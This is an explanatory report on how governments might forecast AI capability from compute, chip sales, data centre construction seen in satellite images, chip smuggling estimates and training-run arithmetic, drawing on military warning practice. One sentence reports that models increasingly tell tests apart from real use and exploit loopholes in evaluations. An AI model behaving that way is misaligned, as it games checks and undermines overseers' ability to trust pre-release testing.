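# Compute, benchmarks, investment and talent flows as leading indicators of AI capability

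## What a leading indicator is and how AI indicators can be compared

A leading indicator is a quantity that tends to change before the thing one wants to predict. Economists watch building permits, for example, because builders apply for them months before a house is built. In artificial intelligence (AI), the aim is to predict increases in what the most capable models can do. Possible leading indicators include purchases of AI chips, data centre construction, investment, researchers changing employers, scores on public tests, and developers' measurements of their own unfinished models.

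Governments want leading indicators of AI capability because their own preparations are slow. The public normally finds out what a model can do on the day its developer releases it, and from that day anyone with an account can use it, including to find security flaws in a hospital's computer network. The hospital needs months to fix them. A ministry that wants staff who can test models must find a budget and then compete with the developers for the same few people, and a legislature can easily spend two years on a bill. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023 with the mission of minimising surprise to the country and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

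Acting on weak signs is also risky. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An indicator eases this dilemma more the earlier it comes and the more often it is right.

### From chip to release

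Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with an order for chips. The developer, or the cloud company that rents computers to it, buys tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and installs them in a data centre with its own large supply of electricity. Raising the money, securing the power and constructing the building typically take a year or more. The resulting capacity is called compute, a word that also refers to the number of operations the chips perform.

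Researchers then use part of that compute for experiments, which are small training runs that test methods and data. Once they have chosen methods and data, they begin pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining can occupy a large share of the chips for weeks or months. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as programming problems and receives rewards for solving them. Before the model is released, the developer's staff test it, sometimes with outside evaluators, and employees start using it in their own work.

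| Stage | Signals that first appear there | Who can usually see them |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, chips, data centre | Funding rounds, capital spending, chip sales, building sites, power contracts | Investors, regulators, buyers of satellite images, often the press |
| Experiments | Researchers moving between organisations, papers on a new method | Anyone who follows careers and publications |
| Pretraining | Training compute, how well the model predicts unseen text | The developer; outsiders can estimate the compute |
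| Reinforcement learning and testing | Scores on private tests | The developer and the testers it admits |
| Internal use | How much of the staff's work the model does | The developer |
| Release | Scores on public benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of tasks | Everyone |

The order is looser in practice than in the table. One data centre serves several models at once, and a developer can give a model it pretrained last year another round of reinforcement learning and release a much better product without building a new data centre. Bengio and colleagues report that gains come increasingly from work after the initial training, including techniques that let a model spend more compute on each answer, although larger initial training runs still help. Tracking data centre construction can therefore miss large gains.

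### Four ways to judge a signal

Lead time is the interval between an indicator's signal and the public release of the model it points to. If a company breaks ground on a data centre eighteen months before it releases the model it trains there, the start of construction has a lead time of eighteen months. A benchmark score that the company publishes in its launch announcement has no lead time. Release is a convenient end point because it has a date, but the danger may begin sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, describes a scenario in which capabilities improve quickly inside the laboratories while outsiders see little until the developers decide to deploy. In that case, a warning one month before release may come several months after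 the laboratory began using the model.

Resolution is how precisely an indicator lets an analyst predict who will gain which ability, how large the gain will be, and when. Suppose a developer's private test shows that an unfinished model finds the security flaw in 60 of 100 programs, up from 20 for its predecessor. An analyst who sees that result knows the company, the skill and the size of the gain, but could learn none of these from a national total of chip imports.

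Manipulability is how easily a developer or a state can hide, fake or inflate a signal. A company that lets a public benchmark's questions into its training data, deliberately or carelessly, gets a higher score with almost no effort, and Sarma and colleagues note evidence of such contamination across widely used tests. A site that draws as much electricity as a city is much harder to conceal.

Public availability describes how outsiders can obtain an indicator. Preprints are free, and satellite images can be bought. The developer holds the record of how a model's errors fell during pretraining, so a government that wants it has to request it or pass a law requiring its disclosure.

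### What intelligence services learned about warning

Military intelligence has the longest record of trying to predict events from preparations. Strategic warning is the attempt to tell weeks or months ahead that an adversary is preparing to attack. The standard account is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook that the US government analyst Cynthia Grabo wrote in the early 1970s and that stayed classified for decades. It distinguishes an indicator, a step that the adversary may be expected to take before hostilities, from an indication, which is information that the step is under way. Analysts list the indicators in advance, partly from logic and partly from what the same country did last time. For AI, the list might include "a developer orders far more chips than its current products need", and a leaked purchase contract would be an indication.

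She also explains why early signs tend to be vague. Analysts once sorted their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range steps. They gave this up, and dropped some of the longest-range items, because a programme to build many submarines is weak evidence of whether a war will start on some later date. A state builds submarines for several purposes and has usually not yet chosen among them. Similarly, the owner of a data centre can use it to train a new model, serve customers of an old one or lease it to a rival, and may decide only after it is built. Each later stage rules out some of these possibilities, so later signs are more specific but give less warning.

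The date is the least reliable part of any warning. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited more than three months, whereas preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took a few days. Grabo cites a count of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early. A company can postpone a release more easily than a general can postpone an offensive, so there is no reason to expect AI indicators to predict dates any better.

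Waiting only for the late, specific signs would be a mistake. Grabo observed that the last days before an attack often bring fewer indications, because the large movements of troops and supplies are over and what remains, such as a staff conference or an order, is hard to detect. She considered an extraordinary buildup of force often the best single sign of intent. AI development is similar in that the large preparations are visible and the decisive ones happen in private. One difference is that a general staff knows what it intends and what its weapons can do, and the military analyst's hardest problem is to discover the intention. AI companies repeatedly announce that they intend to build more capable models, but nobody, including the developer, fully knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained and tested. An informant inside an AI company would therefore be less useful than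 one at a military headquarters.

### False alarms and misses

An indicator can err by signaling a jump in capability that doesn't come (a false alarm) or by failing to signal one that does (a miss). Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can also lead people to ignore later warnings. In the winter of 1939–40 a German officer, Hans Oster, passed the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack in the west 29 times. By May 1940, when Oster gave a week's notice of the true date, the Dutch had stopped listening and did not alert their forces.

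Grabo thought the crucial question about any sign was how rarely it occurs when no war follows. Statisticians address the same question with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a signal appears before a jump than when no jump follows. Suppose a sign preceded eight of the last ten jumps but also appeared in four of ten quiet periods. Its ratio is 2, which is weak evidence. A sign that preceded only three of ten jumps but appeared in just one of thirty quiet periods has a ratio of 9. It is much stronger evidence when it appears, but it misses seven of the ten jumps. Data centre construction is currently too common to be a good sign, because some company is always building. Only a site that is unusually large or hurried by its owner's standards can be strong evidence.

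Grabo told analysts to distinguish true negative indications, which are steps the adversary has demonstrably not taken, from a lack of information. She also told them to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. An absence of rumours about a training run is only a lack of information.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2025) argues that the traditional split between ambiguous and unambiguous warnings gives policymakers a false sense of security, presumably because it encourages them to wait for an unambiguous one. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) objects to judging a warning process as either a success or a failure. This objection applies well to AI, where a forecast can be right about the company and the skill but wrong about the timing by a year.

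How strong a signal has to be depends on what the government plans to do in response. Grabo suggested that officials are most open to early, tenuous warnings when they can respond with a low-risk preliminary step. Hiring testers because of a construction boom would be such a step, but blocking a release would not. She also insisted that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker. In November 1950, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive in Korea, an American intelligence committee judged a major intervention likely, but the allied advance continued. Sarma and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where models have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise against using indicators as automatic triggers for a response, and recommend agreeing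 beforehand which observations should make officials reopen their plans.

### A proposal to monitor AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021) made an early and detailed case that governments should do this systematically for AI. Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, then a new AI company. They argued that technologies such as face recognition and faked videos had caught governments off guard even though the underlying research had been public for a decade, and that convening experts occasionally was too slow a way to learn about such developments. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something once, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect change.

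Many of the measurements Whittlestone and Clark proposed concerned systems already on the market, such as whether face recognition works equally well for people of different skin types and how many deployed systems each sector of the economy has. The rest concerned future developments. Governments would count publications by field, follow scores on established benchmarks, and pay for new tests where none existed, as in robotics. They would also track compute, data, funding and research networks as inputs, along with each actor's share of talent and computing resources. Whittlestone and Clark expected that inputs might sometimes give an earlier warning than performance scores. They reasoned that the potential impact of a language model grows with the compute that goes into it, so knowing where the large concentrations of compute are would show which organisations were likely to build highly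 capable systems.

On the four criteria, that signal provides a long lead time, fair information about "who" and almost none about "what". The proposal also depended on AI developers publishing their work. Its sources were preprints, public code and papers detailed enough to work out the compute used, and according to a footnote, it did not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. Two years later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training compute. An office built to the 2021 plan could still have tracked chips and money, but it would have lost much of its information about the stages in between.

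### What counts as a jump

Whittlestone and Clark were encouraged by scaling laws, regular relationships between the size of a training run and a model's performance, which seemed to make part of the future predictable. Bengio and colleagues, writing in early 2026, are more guarded. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because data or energy run short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Progress is also uneven, with models that excel at difficult tasks failing at simpler ones, so a forecast that models will become "more capable" doesn't specify which tasks they will master next. Even direct testing before release has become less dependable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation.

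For judging indicators, a capability jump is a gain in what the best models can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend would predict. If the leading score on some scale has risen by about ten points a year, a new model that adds five points after six months is on trend, while one that adds twenty in that time is a jump. Whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on which scale is used.

Suppose a task has thirty steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If the chance of a mistake at each step halves with every generation of models, from 20 per cent to 10, 5 and 2.5, the share of whole tasks completed rises from 0.1 per cent to 4, 21 and 47. Progress on each step is smooth and predictable, but someone who tests only whole tasks sees two generations that almost always fail and then a sudden improvement. According to Sarma and colleagues, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported in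 2023 that several abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models improved gradually once researchers scored the probabilities behind the answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

The jump still matters to people who care about the completed task. A ministry worried about automated break-ins has reason to be among them, because an attacker who gets past nine of ten defences is still outside. But where a step-by-step measure is available, it is more useful to the ministry's forecasters because it shows the change first. A test can also hide a jump. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and once the best model scores 95 out of 100, only five points are left to register any improvement. Scales that combine many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are one way around that limit.

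## Chips, construction and power: what can be seen before a model exists

A developer that wants to train a model on a larger scale than anyone has before needs chips that haven't been made yet and a data centre that may not yet be under construction. Outsiders can often see both coming a year or more ahead. Most of what they know comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps open databases of AI chip sales and AI data centres, so the value of these signals depends heavily on how good its methods are.

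### From the chip factory to the first working hall

The slowest steps are the least tied to any particular model. If demand outgrows the chip factories, their owners have to buy more machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, and delivery takes 12 to 18 months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that upgrading a factory takes about two years in all, and building a new one for the most advanced chips takes four to five. A very large power plant optimistically takes two to three years, though the biggest American plants have historically taken two to six. These projects show that the industry expects to grow, but they don't show who will use the extra capacity.

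An order for tens of thousands of chips from existing factories usually takes tens of weeks to arrive, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 to enlarge a research cluster. The data center usually takes longer to build, and its construction is the first step that can be linked to a particular place. Epoch AI dates three milestones for each site: the start of land clearing, the first evidence that the site is operating, and the day its total power capacity reaches one gigawatt (GW), roughly what a million American homes use. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they show land clearing and arrive about every three days, clouds permitting. Sharper commercial images show the roofs going on, then the cooling units, the backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. After the roof is on, workers still have to fit out the interior, install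 the server racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for that, and longer if the cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Build a new factory for advanced chips | 4–5 years |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Build a very large power plant | 2–3 years (historically 2–6) |
| Build a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
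| Go from land clearing to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years |
| Take delivery of tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Go from finished roof to first operation | about 150 days |
| Put a sold chip to work | about 3 months |

Several of these steps overlap, and a determined builder can finish them faster. The AI company xAI built Colossus, a site in Memphis that SpaceX now owns, in 122 days with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government that expected construction to give it a year's notice would have had about four months.

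Epoch AI's rule of thumb, derived from these waits, is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in half a year. At around $3 billion it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion the wait is two to three years. If the rule holds, outsiders can see the biggest increases in compute earliest.

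The rule is rough. According to the essay, the true increase may be half as large, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government in a hurry could speed everything up. The rule also applies to all of a developer's compute, rather than to a single training run. A developer can make its largest run several times bigger, without any sign at a construction site, by giving it a larger share of the chips it already owns. The essay predicted that this could go on for a year or two.

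### Counting the chips that companies sell

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch's database uses estimates, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how they are made. For Nvidia and AMD, the method is to divide revenue by price. AMD reported $12.6 billion of data centre revenue in 2024, which includes ordinary server processors, but it also said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion. Analysts put the price of its main AI chip at $10,000 to $15,000. If that chip had brought in all $5 billion, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 of them. The full calculation splits the revenue among several chip models and repeats the division many times with different plausible prices and revenue shares to produce a range.

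Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what a TPU costs to make. For Amazon, You and colleagues start from installed chips. Two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips in January 2026, which they judged to be around half of all those in use. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis's was about 800,000. You and colleagues favored SemiAnalysis's estimate because its work was far more detailed.

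By this estimate, the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a doubling every nine months, which is slower than the sixfold rise in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant. It suspects a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

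Sales figures cover nearly the whole industry, which no collection of satellite images does, but their lead time is shorter. Companies report revenue after the quarter has ended, and chips start work roughly one quarter after their sale, so many are already running by the time an analyst can count them. Sales figures also give little detail about where the chips are and who uses them. Bogaart and colleagues report that customs records suggest 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Five cloud companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and they rent much of it out.

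### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's analysts find individual data centres through news reports, company statements and planning documents, and sometimes by comparing buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared ground and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They list three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

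Local permits contain details that photographs can't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often the owner and the planned number of buildings. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than their peak demand would require.

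The calculation then runs in three steps. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment reveals how much power the computers can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its footprint, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

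The second step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking that surround the AI chips. For Nvidia's B200 in its usual rack, their product is about 1.74, so the surrounding equipment needs nearly three-quarters as much power as the chips themselves. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, the analysts infer it from their estimates of which companies bought which chips, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. For example, they assume that a Microsoft hall that opened in spring 2025 is full of B200s.

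Finally, they convert the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The last figure is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. As far as the analysts know, most of the largest training runs use this format.

Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses halls owned by Oracle, illustrates the full calculation. Epoch's analysts had six estimates of the power of each building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip calculations. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts chose 147 MW, including cooling, as the most trustworthy. For most operators they assume that total power at peak is 1.4 times IT power (1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon), which leaves 105 MW for the computers. A B200 in this kind of rack draws up to 1.2 kW, or about 2.09 kW with overheads,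 so each building has enough power for about 50,300 chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s, giving roughly 127,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) per building.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus has 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. The figures above give 1,210, but the close match confirms only the arithmetic, since both numbers come from the same method. The building would hold between about 120,000 and 164,000 H100e, depending on which of the six sources is right.

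### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a building's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. A building estimated at 105 MW therefore has about an 80 per cent chance of having a true value between 75 and 147 MW. In the two cases where the analysts learned the real cooling capacity, their estimate was nearly perfect. Where they had some other reference, their estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. But they had adjusted the cooling model to fit those references, so it will probably be less accurate for other designs. Manufacturers' specifications also allow real capacity to be double or half the predicted value, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

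The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the formula gave 1.5 GW for one building. That figure was so absurd for the building's size that it exposed the mistake, but a misidentification that only doubled a plausible number might have gone unnoticed.

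The formula cannot be used on some buildings. Amazon's standard hall has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The analysts expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that operators generally keep water-cooled chillers indoors, and that in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors too. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from images. Its author, who had worked on Epoch's project as a fellow, concedes that satellites cannot see chips but defends the images as a check on construction progress and a rough guide to capacity.

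Epoch's method avoids part of Heim and Pilz's objection because it takes the chip type from sales records, but any error in the type carries over into the result. The two databases also depend on each other. The sales records help to assign chips to buildings, and for Amazon the building data helped to produce the sales records, so agreement between the databases is weaker confirmation than it looks.

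### Coverage and concealment

By 3 December 2026 the data centre database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. It covered about 15 per cent when it launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset, built from public reports, that listed over 500 systems but captured only 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. The sites missing from the database are smaller and more obscure. Those under 100 MW are easy to overlook and could add up to a lot of compute. Some local governments, especially outside the United States, publish no permits online, and without permits an analyst can measure a finished hall but has little idea what the owner will build next.

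These gaps matter less for a warning about the most capable models than the percentage suggests, provided that developers do their largest training runs at their largest sites. A developer could hide its compute by spreading it over many ordinary buildings, but it would lose speed and convenience. Nobody in this literature has documented a company building empty halls or dummy chillers to look stronger. Announcements are an easier way to inflate a signal. The Federation of American Scientists compared company statements with images of a site in Ajman, in the Emirates, and of Colossus in Memphis, and found that the official timelines did not match the activity on the ground. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions "phantom" projects, whose promoters apply for electricity without firm plans to build, so a count of power applications would raise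 many false alarms.

Analysts can also overlook sites that only later become AI data centres. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began in 2017 as a conventional data centre, and the company converted it to AI use in early 2025. An analyst who ruled it out in 2024 would have missed what became one of the largest AI sites in the world.

### The largest sites, and how forecasts of them turned out

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus, in Memphis, held the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Its successor, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now leads with the equivalent of 1,112,000 by Epoch AI's count. Power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

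In June 2026 Epoch projected that Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2 million H100e in October 2027, a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, 3.5 million that November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million in January 2028. On this schedule no site overtakes Colossus 2 for more than a year, and then three do within about three months. Epoch's data on Hyperion begin in December 2024, when the site had no capacity, so outsiders will have watched it for about three years before its first phase runs. A ministry that followed construction as well as the largest operating site could have anticipated both the long pause and the tripling that followed.

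The dates are less reliable than the sizes. In November 2025 Epoch's researchers expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. Colossus 2 was due in February, but in April it had only about half of its present computing capacity. Abilene was due in July, but by June the researchers expected it to reach full size in November. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, was a borderline case for March. In late November it had 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 950 MW in total. All three sites were later than forecast, as were most of the mistimed attacks in Grabo's count.

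Forecasts a few months ahead did better, but not uniformly. The June list put Abilene at a million H100e from 1 November, and the late November ranking gives it 1,019,000. The June list also had Cedar Rapids reaching 990,000 by mid-November, but the site is missing from the November top five, even though the fifth-largest site had only 637,000. Estimates of current capacity can also change. The June list showed Prometheus as the largest site in late May, at 760,000, but it is also missing from the November top five. Either the analysts had cut their estimate or they had redrawn the site's boundaries.

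The images don't show who uses the building. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for any one site are often secret.

### Seeing a rival from outside: Huawei at Horinger

An American analyst can check an American site against permits and company announcements, but may have far less to check against abroad. The most fully described foreign example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) works out the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images, Huawei's documents and estimates of chip sales.

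The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye checked satellite images for signs that these four were operating. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghost images surround the fans, because a satellite camera records the colours at slightly different moments and the turning blades move in between. Based on these signs, three of the four buildings were operating in August 2026.

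Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the stages of the site's construction. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. The local government announced a completion filing for the fourth around 23 September, and the analysts added three months for fitting out the servers to estimate when it would be running. A further building was under construction in August, and they expect it to open in early 2028, since earlier ones took about two years from the first structure to full operation.

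Estimating how many chips the halls hold required more assumptions. The analysts cut the power figure by about a quarter because reported server-rack occupancy in the area is 76 per cent. They also assumed that chips start operating four months after they are sold, which meant that nearly all of them would be Huawei's Ascend 910C, a processor with about three-quarters of the speed of an H100. Their estimate for the three working buildings was 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the interval would be less than 13 per cent.

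The method was therefore precise enough to show whether this site could rival the largest American ones, which was probably the question that mattered most to a foreign government. The top of its error range was about four times the bottom, which is too wide to rank Horinger among Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye think that two others may equal or slightly exceed it. The warning could also come early. Anyone who bought images in late 2023 could have watched the ground being cleared, but could not yet have known how many of the buildings would get the cooling that marks a hall for AI.

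### Smuggled chips

Chip sales and construction sites can mislead when chips end up somewhere other than where records show. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. In the largest case so far, prosecutors in March 2026 arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and accused him of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

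Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It discounts these for claims that may be false, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. The scaling assumes that investigators and reporters catch about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers that journalists have found in the Chinese grey market by the volume each seems to handle, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be around a third of all the AI compute in China, and the top of the interval more than half.

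Other estimates are similar. A model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number, and Epoch's second estimate uses the same approach and some of the same inputs.

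Trade statistics offer a separate check. Chinese customs figures show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysian figures show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the gap consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. Official documents capture far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Its trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS considers these counts almost certainly too low.

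The size of this unknown is the main problem for anyone estimating a rival's capacity. The central smuggling estimate is eight times Horinger's capacity, and the gap between its lower and upper bounds is sixteen times. Smuggled chips still need a building with power and cooling, so satellite images may well show where they went, but an analyst will then assume the wrong chip type. Horinger's 170 MW of Ascend chips provide about 81,000 H100e, or 480 per megawatt. The same 170 MW filled with B200s, as at Abilene, would provide around 210,000 H100e, and the two halls could look the same from above. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. Those chips never enter China, so neither the smuggling estimates nor images of Chinese sites would include them.

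## How well computing power predicts what a model can do

An analyst who knows that a company has 100,000 chips still has to estimate how large a training run the company will do with them and how capable the resulting model will be. Each estimate adds error. The size of a training run has also become a weaker predictor of a model's ability since 2024, because developers have found ways to improve models with little extra compute.

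### From a cluster to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The total is a product of five quantities:

training compute = chips in the fleet × share given to the run × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer gives 100,000 H100e to one run for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 35 per cent utilisation:

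100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The H100e figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are for 8-bit numbers. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers gets half the speed, and the same run comes to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two analysts with the same facts about a cluster can therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of two if they assume different number formats.

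Utilisation depends on the kind of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning it assumes 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At 10 per cent, the 100,000 chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. As developers do more reinforcement learning, a run with the same total FLOP needs more chips or more time.

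According to Epoch AI, the largest language models' training time has also risen, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Stretching the 90-day run to nine months would triple its compute without adding chips.

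Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which has been about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The number of chips per run rose 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. These multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because the data are incomplete for some models. The number of chips accounts for about 40 per cent of the growth.

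### The unknown share

Outsiders know least about how much of its fleet a developer gives to one run. OpenAI is the best case, because it disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The size of the fleet is thus fairly well known. What a 90-day run at 35 per cent utilisation would amount to is not:

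| Share of OpenAI's fleet | Chips (H100e) | FLOP, 8-bit | FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 870,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% | 174,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 87,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% | 17,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

The top row shows roughly what OpenAI could do if it stopped all other research. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share that goes to final training runs is probably far smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

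The same estimate is possible for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026 and both publish most of their models. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Their share of FLOP is likely to be higher, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

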